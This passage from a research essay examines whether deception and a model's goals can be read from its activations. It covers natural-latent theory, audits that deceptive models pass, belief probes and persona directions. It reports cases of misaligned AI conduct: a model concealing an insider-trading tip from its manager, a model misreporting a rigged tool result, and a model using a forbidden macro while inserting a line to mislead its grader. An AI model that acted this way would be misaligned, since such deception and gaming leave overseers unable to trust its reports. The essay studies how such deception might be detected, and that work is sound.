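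Critics had made a similar complaint about Wentworth's earlier results. One of them, the telephone theorem, concerns information passed along an endless chain of variables. In the limit, a quantity that stops changing from one link to the next carries all the surviving information about the first variable. Wentworth cited this to support the claim that small summaries exist. However, a chain that copies every detail perfectly also satisfies the theorem, and its summary is as large as the original. Wentworth has since agreed that he claimed too much.

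The endless chain was itself a problem, because we have only finitely many windows from which to explain the concept of a window, and a result about an infinite limit need not hold even approximately for them. Most useful concepts also matter at some distances and not at others. A gear's rotation matters to someone standing next to it, but noise hides it long before the next galaxy. Wentworth conceded this point too, and said that finite cases had turned out to be harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem improves on this because it applies to as few as two observables and comes with an explicit error. In 2023 he also accepted that his results ignored how abstractions are encoded, and said he was working on it. The newer theorem still doesn't cover encoding, which is the most important gap for anyone who wants to build a probe.

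Another objection is that the answer depends on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always in the same half of a box, left or right. We can work out which half from the position of either particle, so this information is redundant. But we can also describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them. Then we can work out the half from the midpoint but not from the distance, so the information is no longer redundant. Both descriptions are common in physics.

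Wentworth answers that the world has a preferred division because causes act locally. Variables that combine distant places are unlikely to match what any agent senses. This probably works for gears and gases, but it is less clear that it works for text or behaviour, which may have no obvious notion of place. The 2025 theorem does not settle the dispute, since it assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on X₁ and X₂. The choice of observables also affects the size of the error. Wentworth and Lorell note that treating 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 separate observables gives a poor bound, and that treating them as two batches of 500 should give a much better one.

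### Sensors, goals and training data

Convergence may also depend more on the learners than on the world. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that two systems will share abstractions only if they have similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals. For instance, a system with a black-and-white camera may never form the concept of blue.

Its main example is a game on a grid of 36 pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Another scores points for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the middle. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "edge" and "middle". The players have the same world, sensors and constraints, but their different goals lead them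 to different concepts. A player with unlimited memory might not form any categories, because it could store a separate rule for every pixel.

Wentworth replied in the comments that the hypothesis requires similar environments, but not similar sensors, constraints or goals. Humans can't see radio waves, for example, but formed the concept once they were capable enough to need it. He wrote that finding systems with different goals that fail to converge would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. He added that the systems' goals and constraints must reward general-purpose capabilities, and the systems must actually acquire them. Weaker systems may use only some of the natural abstractions.

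On these terms, the pixel game isn't a counterexample, because neither player needs general capabilities. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. Whenever two systems fail to converge, a defender can say that one wasn't general enough, unless someone has specified in advance how general a system has to be.

The game also shows that a useful concept need not be a natural latent. If each pixel starts out black or white independently of the others, the starting grid has no natural latent except a constant. "Top half" is useful only because of how the first player scores points. Human concepts that depend on human purposes might not be natural latents either, in which case the theorem would not guarantee that they can be translated.

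Even the description of a gas may depend on the observer more than it seems to. To calculate a gas's entropy, physicists group its detailed states into larger cells, whose size the laws of motion do not determine. Observers with different instruments might prefer different groupings. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the world still limits which groupings are useful for prediction, and that an observer who ignored a gas's energy would predict its behaviour badly. The theorem is compatible with both positions because it takes the choice of observables as given and identifies the natural latent for that choice, if there is one.

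A broader objection, made in 2026, is to the inference that convergence makes alignment easier, not to the mathematics. Physics uses different concepts at different scales, and its theories do not always merge smoothly. Mathematical results about well-behaved latents therefore don't show that all capable learners will settle on a single set of concepts. Today's networks may resemble one another mainly because they learn from the same human photographs, text and code, recorded with instruments that people designed. If so, their concepts match ours because of how developers train them, and different training could weaken the match. A model that learned mostly from protein structures or its own experiments might form concepts that we would find hard to understand.

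This explanation is compatible with using human concepts to study current language models, since a model trained on human text has probably learned many of them, whether or not they are natural in Wentworth's sense. But it is a weaker basis for a guarantee than the natural abstractions hypothesis. The fixed-reader guarantee has to cover future models in advance, and a defender of natural abstractions could hope for this. Shared training data only gives reason to expect the same concepts in models with similar training, so the explanation has to be checked again whenever the training changes.

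## Whether deception and a model's own goals are natural abstractions

A language model trained on human text has probably learned the concept of deception, because people write about it constantly. To predict what a con man in a novel will say next, a model has to track what he knows, what his victim believes and what he stands to gain. But a detector has to identify when the model itself is deceiving someone or, to catch the problem earlier, when it has a goal that would lead it to deceive. A model could represent the general concept of deception without representing its own deception or its own goal.

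### The concept and the particular case

The general concept of deception is the strongest candidate for a natural abstraction. Wentworth and Lorell explain how a kind of thing, such as "dog", can give rise to a natural latent even though no single dog reveals much about dogs in general. They take a thousand or more randomly chosen dogs as the first observable and another thousand as the second. Either batch is large enough to give a good estimate of the general properties of dogs, so those properties are redundant. Once we know them, we can learn little more about the dogs in one batch from the dogs in the other. Two large batches of stories about liars should work similarly. From either, a reader could learn that liars usually know the truth, have something to gain and try to stay consistent.

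The concept of deception has fuzzy edges, but this isn't a serious objection to calling it a natural abstraction. In AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth treats the whale as a borderline case. It has a body like a fish's and the genome of a mammal, and "fish" is still a useful category. He would suspect that a word didn't refer to a natural abstraction if people became confused whenever they used it with one another. "Deception" passes this test fairly well, since people argue about bluffing and role-play but agree about fraud. A detector still has to classify the borderline cases, and the concept can be natural without determining how to classify them.

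Even if a model has a general concept of deception, finding out whether it is deceiving someone now requires information about that particular case. The model might apply the concept to fictional characters and to its users without ever applying it to itself. The direction for deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, mentioned earlier, may reflect only the general concept.

A model may well have a state that marks its own lies, since a record of what it had made up would be useful for keeping a false story consistent over a long conversation. But this argument rests on the demands of the task, and the natural abstractions hypothesis adds little to it. In the interview, Wentworth describes abstraction as mostly about the structure of the world, and treats the internal organisation of a trained system as a separate subject. That leaves open both whether the internal organisation comes to reflect the world's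 structure and whether it also reflects facts about the system itself.

### Deception that passes its audits

We can use the redundancy condition of the natural latents theorem to test whether "this model is deceptive" is a natural latent. This application is our own illustration, not Wentworth and Lorell's. Suppose that 1% of models are deceptive. Let X₁ be a model's behaviour in audits and X₂ its behaviour outside them. Before we see either, our uncertainty about whether the model is deceptive is

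−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits.

Redundancy requires X₁ and X₂ each to remove nearly all of this uncertainty on its own. If a deceptive model behaves in audits exactly as an honest one would, the audits remove none of the uncertainty. The redundancy error is then 0.081 bits, the maximum for a latent this rare.

The next table covers the case where audits expose some deceptive models and never flag an honest one as deceptive, mediation holds exactly, and behaviour outside audits reveals deception at least as well as behaviour during them. In this case, the theorem guarantees that any mediator leaves at most twice the redundancy error.

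| Share of deceptive models that audits expose | Uncertainty after the audit (bits) | The theorem's bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.081 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.045 | 0.091 |
| 90% | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| 99% | 0.0015 | 0.0029 |

A bound above 0.081 bits tells us nothing, because the initial uncertainty was only 0.081 bits. The bound falls below that only when audits expose more than about 56% of deceptive models, and such audits are already a fairly useful detector that doesn't read activations. A different prior would change these numbers, but if one of the observables is what an auditor sees, the theorem would still apply only where the auditor could already tell whether a model is deceptive.

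The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the observables. A developer fooled by a model expects it to behave the same way outside audits as during them. If the model plans to behave differently and can predict that it will, its prediction about X₂ differs from the developer's, so the assumption fails for the kind of deception a detector needs to catch.

Two agents' natural latents can differ greatly even when their predictions nearly agree. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell describe a channel that carries a million-bit message. One agent is almost certain that the channel copies the message perfectly, while the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so the KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, which is small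 compared with the length of the message. But the first agent's natural latent is the entire message and the second agent's is a constant, and each satisfies the conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit.

These agents don't seem to nearly agree, since they expect opposite things to happen, which suggests that KL divergence is a poor measure of agreement here. But a developer who is almost sure that audits predict later behaviour would disagree in much the same way with a model that is almost sure audits don't. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a bound that allows for small disagreements, for latents constructed in one particular way, though they call it mediocre.

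### Steps and layers as observables

A defender of natural abstractions could reply that behaviour in audits is a bad choice of observable, because audits are where a deceptive model has most reason to leave no trace of its deception. The steps of a long plan, or several layers of the network, might be better observables if the intention to deceive leaves traces throughout them.

For example, suppose that a pattern appears in a deceptive model's activations at 20% of the steps in a long task, and in an honest model's at 10%. If the prior probability of deception is 1%, seeing the pattern once raises it only to about 2%. But if the steps are independent, the pattern would appear about 200 times in 1,000 steps of a deceptive model and about 100 times in 1,000 steps of an honest one, and random variation would almost never be large enough to hide that difference. If X₁ is one batch of 1,000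 steps and X₂ is another, either batch would be enough to detect the deception, much as either batch of dogs is enough to learn what dogs are like.

This is the best reply available, and it could be correct. Someone would have to show that the intention is present throughout the task, because a model might instead compute what to conceal from scratch at each step, much as the earlier chess program finds each discovered attack from scratch. They would also have to show that the information shared across batches is the intention, because the steps of a plan also share a topic, a user and a set of instructions, all of which are redundant too.

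Even if someone showed both, the theorem would only imply that the intention is in whatever links the two batches. In a language model this includes the weights, which are the same at every step. If the weights give the model a standing tendency to deceive, they can explain the link, and no single activation has to reveal the tendency. A detector might then need to combine readings from a thousand steps.

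Each layer adds to a running sum, so information from an early layer often survives into later ones, and an intention could easily be redundant across layers. But to confirm this, we would have to recover the intention from each layer separately, which is what we wanted the theorem to guarantee we could do.

In the progress report *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth acknowledges that much remains to be done, and separates research that starts from the physical world from research that starts from minds. Research on the physical side has shown that information that lasts, such as the energy of a gas, must be recoverable from many different moments. A lasting goal might be recoverable in the same way. How networks represent the structure they learn is still "wide open". Wentworth proposes to train different kinds of network on data from real physical systems and look for similarities in what they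 represent and how they represent it. That might eventually support a claim about the format of representations.

### The case for natural goals

Wentworth thinks agency is a natural abstraction. In the AXRP interview, he places it "squarely on the clean side" of the concepts that a good theory should capture. He classes it as a mathematical abstraction, like information, rather than a physical one, like a water bottle. But he also says in the interview that his framework doesn't yet handle mathematical abstractions such as groups and fields, and his 2023 plan still lists abstraction in pure mathematics as the biggest gap. His confidence about agency therefore goes beyond what his theorems show.

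The bacterium *E. coli* shows why he finds this view attractive. It keeps swimming while the concentration of sugar rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. If someone drops a sugar cube into a tray of these bacteria, the bacteria soon gather around it. An observer who knows only that they seek sugar can predict this wherever they start, without understanding the chemistry of their sensors. A goal is then a small summary that predicts behaviour in many situations, much as temperature summarises a gas.

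Wentworth also suggests that we have most reason to care about agents that affect distant things. Most details of an action fade with distance, so such an agent has to act through the few quantities whose effects last. If a model had a lasting aim of affecting distant things, the aim might show in many tasks, including some where the model had no reason to hide it. A developer could perhaps learn to recognise the aim in those tasks and then look for it in others.

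### The case against

The same bacterium illustrates the opposite view. Its behaviour fits a rule that involves no goal: keep going while the signal improves, otherwise turn at random. If a useless chemical set off the same sensor, the bacteria would presumably gather around that as well. Watching them around sugar cannot show whether they are seeking the sugar or the signal.

A trained model might be a large collection of such rules, each tied to the situations in which training rewarded it. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2023) describes how human feedback can reward a model for hiding problems, which leads it to develop many heuristics that tend to hide them. The model would then regularly mislead people without having a single aim that a probe could find. Whether this counts as deception depends on how we define intent, but a developer would want to know about it either way.

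Wentworth has also tried a toy version of identifying an agent in a physical system. He took equations biologists had developed to describe how *E. coli* steers, and searched them for an embedded probabilistic model of the environment. The calculation was extremely unstable because the equations allowed far too many different answers. He concludes that the usual definitions of an agent leave out some constraints, perhaps including the requirement that an agent's internal variables correspond to real things around it. This is plausible, but he says nobody yet knows all the constraints.

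Well-organised behaviour need not come from a single fixed goal, and financial markets are an example. An ideal market may have no utility function, which would assign a number to each outcome, even though nobody can exploit the market. Certain theorems seem to imply that any system nobody can exploit must act as if it were maximising such a function. In Wentworth's example, the traders in a market start with 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares between them and end up with 150 of each. They might then exchange the two kinds of share at two to one after one sequence of trades, but at one to one after another, because a different group of traders has become rich.

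Wentworth takes this as a reason to improve the theory of agency rather than abandon it. But if a model's tendencies compete in a similar way, what it pursues could depend on the conversation so far. A probe fitted at one point in a conversation might then be inaccurate at another.

Human values may be a useful comparison. Wentworth has put at least 85% probability on both the natural abstractions hypothesis being true and the things people care about being natural abstractions. He is less certain that human values are themselves natural abstractions, mainly because they can differ so widely between cultures. People are also poor at reporting their own values. When someone tells him their favourite food is kale salad, he suspects they are thinking of how the answer sounds. If models are similar, the things a model's goals are about may be easier to identify than the goals themselves.

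A comment on *The Plan* of 2025 goes further and argues that concepts such as love and humour depend on the architecture of the human mind and may be unnatural for an AI. Conversely, a goal that depended on a model's architecture might not match any concept its developers have, even if the model and its developers agreed on everything in the outside world.

The answer to this dispute probably varies between models. A model that pursues the same aim through days of varied work needs something to carry that aim from one step to the next more than a model that answers short, unrelated questions, which could manage with separate habits. Evidence about goals in one of these models would therefore be weak evidence about the other.

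### Knowing the objective and pretending to share it

Natural abstractions could even make deception more likely. If the objective that developers train a model towards, such as helping people, is a natural abstraction, the model will probably learn accurately what that objective is. But a model with a different goal also needs this knowledge, because to keep its goal through training it has to work out how a model that shared the objective would behave. Some researchers also suspect that training might produce such a deceptive model more easily than an aligned one, since learning about the training process may change a model less than adopting the intended goal would.

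A plausible counterargument is that if the objective is easy to learn, training is also more likely to give the model that objective as its goal rather than a rough substitute. The model would then have no other goal to hide. We can't use the natural abstractions hypothesis to determine which effect is larger, because it concerns the concepts a system uses, not the system's goals. Two chess players may judge a position by the same features, such as the remaining pieces and the safety of each king, while each tries to beat the other.

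Wentworth also separates concepts from goals in his forecast. In *The Plan* of 2023, he expects networks to acquire roughly human concepts, but recalls giving only about a 10% chance that rewarding models in the obvious ways, and fixing problems as they appear, would align them. His main worry is that human raters make systematic errors, so a model that predicts their ratings well has to learn those errors too. "What people want" and "what people will approve of" could both be natural abstractions, and where they differ, training on ratings rewards the model for getting approval. A model that represented both would have much of what it needs to mislead its raters. But an honest assistant would also have good reason to represent both, so finding the two concepts in a model would not show that it was deceptive.

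## Reading what a model believes and reading that it intends to deceive

A deception detector could use a model's activations to estimate either whether the model represents a given statement as true or whether it is choosing its words to cause a false belief. Belief is the easier target because researchers can test a detector of belief on statements whose truth they know. Many researchers therefore hope to catch deception by reading what a model believes and comparing it with what the model says.

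### Intent

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues gave a formal definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate and apply. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T has a false belief about φ, and
- S does not believe φ.

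Belief and intention are defined here by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, meaning it would be willing to switch to the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

In their example, S is strong with a probability of 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T then decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. T attacks only when S retreats, so a weak S gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, and it defends. If T were certain never to attack, a weak S would retreat, because it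 would get 3 points for retreating and only 2 for defending. The deception is intentional because a weak S defends in order to prevent the attack. T falsely believes that S is strong, because it acts as it would if it had seen a strong S and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one.

On this definition, S has no belief about its own type, because its behaviour doesn't depend on its type. It defends whether it is strong or weak. S can still count as deceptive, because it only has to lack the belief that it is strong. A system can therefore count as deceptive without any internal state that contradicts its signal.

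Sahbane and colleagues could check the definition with a program that tried every possible setting of two small games. Nobody has a comparable list of payoffs and policies for a language model. Intention also depends on what S would do in other circumstances, as with the whining dog, and a single activation may not record that.

Some researchers define deception without intent. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a definition from research on animal behaviour because the field hasn't settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects on the receiver. This makes sense for measuring harm, but it doesn't identify a state to look for in a model's activations. To read intent from activations, researchers need a definition that includes it, such as the one in *Beyond Prompt-Induced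 Lies* (2025), which requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false.

### Belief

For people, economists can measure belief through bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not want it, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out. But researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, and can restart it as often as they like. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine the output. They set four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

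- Accuracy: the readings should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: a statement and its negation should get opposite readings, and two wordings of the same claim should get the same one.
- Uniformity: one method of decoding should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the state should guide what the model does.

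Requiring that a model use the information is stricter than a detector needs, but without this requirement, we would call any retained information a belief. Accuracy and coherence together are not enough, because properties other than truth can satisfy both.

Accuracy can also be tested only on statements of settled fact. A developer would want to know whether a model believes that a safeguard is adequate, or that nobody will check a certain log. There may be no agreed answer against which to check such readings, so the developer would have to rely on uniformity, hoping that a reader tested on statements about capital cities also works on statements about safeguards.

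Asking the model afterwards is a poor substitute, because it may make up its report of an earlier secret or belief when asked. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two open-weight models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice of its own. The models still named an option when asked later, and their answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt stated the secret choice instead, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, so they could keep a secret when they had one.

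### Comparing belief with assertion

Suppose we could read a model's beliefs perfectly and flagged the model whenever it asserted something it represented as false. The table applies this rule to four cases, using examples from earlier.

| Case | The model's belief about what it says | Flagged? | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lie: a shop assistant claims a feature that its data shows is missing | False | Yes | Yes |
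| Misleading truth: a seller mentions a fund's strong returns and omits its risks | True | No | Yes |
| Bluff: a shop assistant claims a feature without knowing whether it is there | None either way | No | It can be |
| Role: a fictional agent insists that the documents are secure | False | Yes | Not if everyone treats it as fiction |

The comparison detects the plain lie but misses the misleading truth and the bluff, and it wrongly flags the role as deceptive. Under Ward's definition, the bluff can count as deception if the customer ends up with a false belief, because S only has to lack the belief it is spreading.

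We can partly repair all three failures. For the misleading truth, we could check whether the model believes what the client will conclude, such as that the fund is safe, instead of whether it believes what the seller said. For the bluff, we could flag confident claims that no belief supports, although this would also catch careless guesses. For the role, we would need to know whether the model expects anyone to be deceived. The repairs for the misleading truth and the role both require reading how the model represents its listener, which is already part of reading intent.

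Even a plain mismatch between a model's belief and its answer can be an accident, because models usually draw each token at random from a set of likely ones. Shkolnikov showed models a log and asked factual questions about it, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. When the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

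### Changing what the listener knows

If a model says something false in order to mislead, it should be less inclined to say it when the listener already knows the truth. Shkolnikov tested this with a simulated trading system called Alpha, which trades on a private tip about a merger. Someone then asks Alpha whether it received non-public information before the announcement. In one version of the prompt, Alpha's manager Amy doesn't know what prompted the trade, and in the other, she has already seen the tip. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more strongly the models preferred to conceal the tip when Amy didn't know about it. Shkolnikov measured this preference from the models' probabilities before sampling any answer.

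| Questions | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33 | 13 |
| Positively framed | 59 | 25 |
| Negatively framed | 8 | 1 |

What Amy knows clearly affects the answer, and this effect is better evidence of intent than a falsehood alone. But for one model the effect nearly disappears when the question is phrased negatively, and a follow-up on how the prompt worded Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

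The goal behind the concealment is less clear. In positively framed questions, telling Gemma that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns raised concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains. It still raised concealment by 3 points when concealment forfeited the gains, which we would not expect from a model pursuing returns. This comparison was exploratory, and the checks on whether the models had understood the payoffs fell below standard. Shkolnikov concludes that none of the experiments shows that the model itself has a deceptive objective, since the prompt supplied Alpha's role and the strategy may have come from the training data.

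These experiments changed prompts and did not look for intent in the activations. Pairs of runs that end in the same false answer, one with Amy informed and one with her uninformed, could provide labels for an intent probe. However, a probe fitted on them might detect only the prompt's description of Amy.

### Intentions without a variable

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that there may be no single internal variable for an intent probe to find. When we say that a model wants to mislead someone, we are giving an intentional description, which treats the model as an agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. An algorithmic description gives the steps by which the model computes its output. The post discusses four ways the two descriptions could be related. In the most convenient, a simple correspondence, one algorithmic variable matches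 one intentional state. The refusal direction is an example, since we can replace the statement that the model has decided to refuse with a reading of that direction.

An intentional state may be a composite of simpler states. Strategic deception plausibly requires a model of the world, of oneself, and of the user, along with long-term pursuit of a goal and a way to hide one's reasoning. Each of these might have its own variable, and the post recommends studying them separately. But a good teacher also models the student and pursues a long-term goal, so no component alone would be suspicious. Requiring all five at once would miss many cases of deception. If five detectors each find their component in 90% of deceptive episodes, and their errors are independent, all five components are detected in only 59% of those episodes.

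A state may also have redundant or overlapping representations. A network might store one fact in three slightly different ways, and which one it uses might depend on the wording of the question. A probe for one version could then miss the others.

The hardest possibility is that the state emerges from the whole computation. In the Game of Life, patterns called gliders travel across the grid, although gliders aren't part of the rules. The post's other example is a chess program that searches ahead. Suppose it is comparing two moves. After move A, the opponent's replies lead to positions it scores at 3 and 5, and after move B, to positions it scores at 9 and 1. The program assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, and it plays A. We can say that the program knows A is better, but this preference lies in the search and isn't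 stored as a fact.

The example is slightly less troubling than it sounds. Once the search has finished, the program holds the numbers 3 and 1, and someone who knew where to look could read the preference from them just before the move. The reason for a move could be harder to find, as with the earlier chess program's discovered attacks. If a program left a pawn undefended because it predicted that a careless opponent would take it, we would say it was setting a trap, but its memory would contain only positions, predicted replies and scores.

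The post even suggests that looking for an algorithmic counterpart of an intention may be a category mistake. It compares this to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who sees all the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

Commenters thought this too strong. They argued that some states, such as refusal, have simple counterparts, and that researchers can make progress on those without a general theory of how the two kinds of description relate. They added that even an intention spread across a network is implemented somewhere, and that narrowing it down to half the network would be useful. The two sides turned out to be fairly close, since the post's defenders accepted that simple correspondences may exist for some states and objected mainly to assuming one for every state that matters.

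That leaves open whether the presence condition holds for deception. Refusal is also a favourable case, because developers deliberately train models to refuse and have plenty of examples to test a reader on.

### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders produce text from activations, so nobody has to decide in advance which state to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training reduces the average of

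‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the two. The descriptions therefore have to carry information about the activation, but nothing in this objective requires them to be true or even readable. To keep them readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text written by another model. The finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an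 output, supported this. It showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 contributed more than one for numbers ending in 92.

Whether the model's belief matched its assertion depends on which statement we check. The model seems to have believed that the answer was 491, and it said so. But if we take its reply as a report of what the tool returned, the reply was false, and the model had the tool's output in its context. A belief reader that checked only the arithmetic would not detect this mismatch.

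The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the misreported answer and not at the tokens before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model was registering a discrepancy, not planning to deceive. The timing supports this inference, because a transformer chooses each token using the activation at the previous position. It isn't conclusive, since they read only one layer and a plan might have been present at another. Still, a detector that searched the descriptions for the word "deception" would have flagged this episode, which probably involved no plan to deceive.

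Another case is closer to reading intent. Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, used one anyway, and put a line in its script stating that no macro had been used. The descriptions referred to a grader and treated the line as a way to mislead it, though the model's written output mentioned neither the grader nor this purpose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are cautious about such readings. The descriptions often contain false claims about the input text, such as quotations that aren't there, and further training did not make these much rarer. Broad themes are more reliable than details, as are claims that recur at several tokens. But the researchers could check reliability only for claims about the text, where they knew the truth, and not for claims about what the model believed or planned. The verbalizer is a large language model, so it could infer things that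 the activation doesn't contain, which is a version of the earlier problem with unrestricted readers. It might also miss information that a model can't put into words. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which takes too much computation for continuous monitoring.

It did help in a test where researchers had given a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated auditor with the tool, but without the model's training data, found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained traces of the motive, and some of what it wrote may have come from those traces rather than from the activations.

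### Knowledge directions and persona directions

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried to read knowledge and deceptiveness along separate directions without using labelled lies. They were particularly interested in cases where a model can answer a hazardous question but says "I do not know the answer", which an honest model may also say when it does not know.

To find the knowledge direction, they took 60 questions whose answers the model knew and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denials into the model's reply after every question and averaged the activations over those replies for each set. The direction is the average for known questions minus the average for unanswerable ones, as in a mass-mean probe. Because the replies are identical, their wording can't produce the difference.

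To find the persona directions, Al Zami and colleagues had the model play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracted the honest group's average activation from the deceptive group's. To an earlier set of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, they added four characters who deny knowing things they know and six honest counterparts.

On Llama-3.3-70B, a direction built from these ten new roles alone mostly detected the words "I do not know". It flagged 88% of the false denials, but also 95% of the honest ones. It flagged none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

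The next table covers only replies with matching wording. For Gemma, only the opening sentence matched. The last column gives the 97.5th percentile of AUROC for random directions on the same replies.

| Model | Best main persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
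| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction clearly beat the random ones on Llama and Mistral, narrowly beat them on Qwen, and did not beat them on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. A persona direction clearly beat the random ones only on Mistral. Adding the two kinds of direction gave a score of 0.787 on Llama, no better than the knowledge direction alone. Persona directions did better on some other kinds of lie, though not on every model.

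The knowledge direction may not measure knowledge. The lies and the honest denials were answers to different questions, so a difference in topic could explain part of the result. The known and unanswerable questions used to build the direction also differed in form, and a classifier given only their text could tell them apart 95% of the time. Al Zami and colleagues also tested the direction on models trained to hide the user's gender. It scored 0.861 on Llama, slightly above the random limit of 0.824, but only 0.440 on Mistral.

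The persona directions are a doubtful measure of intent, because they come from characters that the researchers told the model to play. Adding one to Llama's activations lowered its average score for disclosing an unfavourable fact from 0.48 to 0.20, where 1 is full disclosure. But its answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may have lowered the score mainly by making Llama speak in their style.

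Even a direction that perfectly tracked a model's knowledge would only show that a denial was false. A model that answers a hazardous question with "I do not know" may intend the user to believe that it can't help, or it may have learned the phrase as a polite way to refuse. Its knowledge and words would be the same in both cases, and only its intent would differ.

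## Why many different directions can look like truth

To compare what a model believes with what it says, a developer needs a way to read its beliefs. Suppose the linear representation hypothesis holds for truth, so that some direction separates the statements a model represents as true from those it represents as false. The developer still has to find that direction, and other directions may fit the available data equally well. Researchers have studied this requirement, the identification condition, more closely for truth than for deception.

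### Searching for truth without labels

A probe fitted on human labels can learn only from questions that people can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave the model one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". A linear probe turns the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that each text is true. The fit minimises the average of

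(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term penalises probabilities close to 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

A probe could also get a low penalty by detecting which texts end in "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No".

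Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. The most promising result came from UnifiedQA, a model whose own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when a series of wrongly answered questions preceded each new one. The accuracy of CCS did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after), so the method seemed able to recover correct answers from a model's internal representations even when the model's output was wrong.

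The result held in the part of UnifiedQA that reads the question, but in the part that writes the answer, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues also found that models behaved similarly when the preceding answers were correct, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. They also did not test the method on models that lie.

The penalty also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Reversing every answer leaves the first term unchanged and makes little difference to the second. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate, which requires labels. They suggested that conjunctions could identify the "true" end without labels. For example, if half of a set of independent statements are true, only a quarter of the statements of the form "A and B" are, so "true" should be the less common answer for those statements.

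### Any feature can satisfy the penalty

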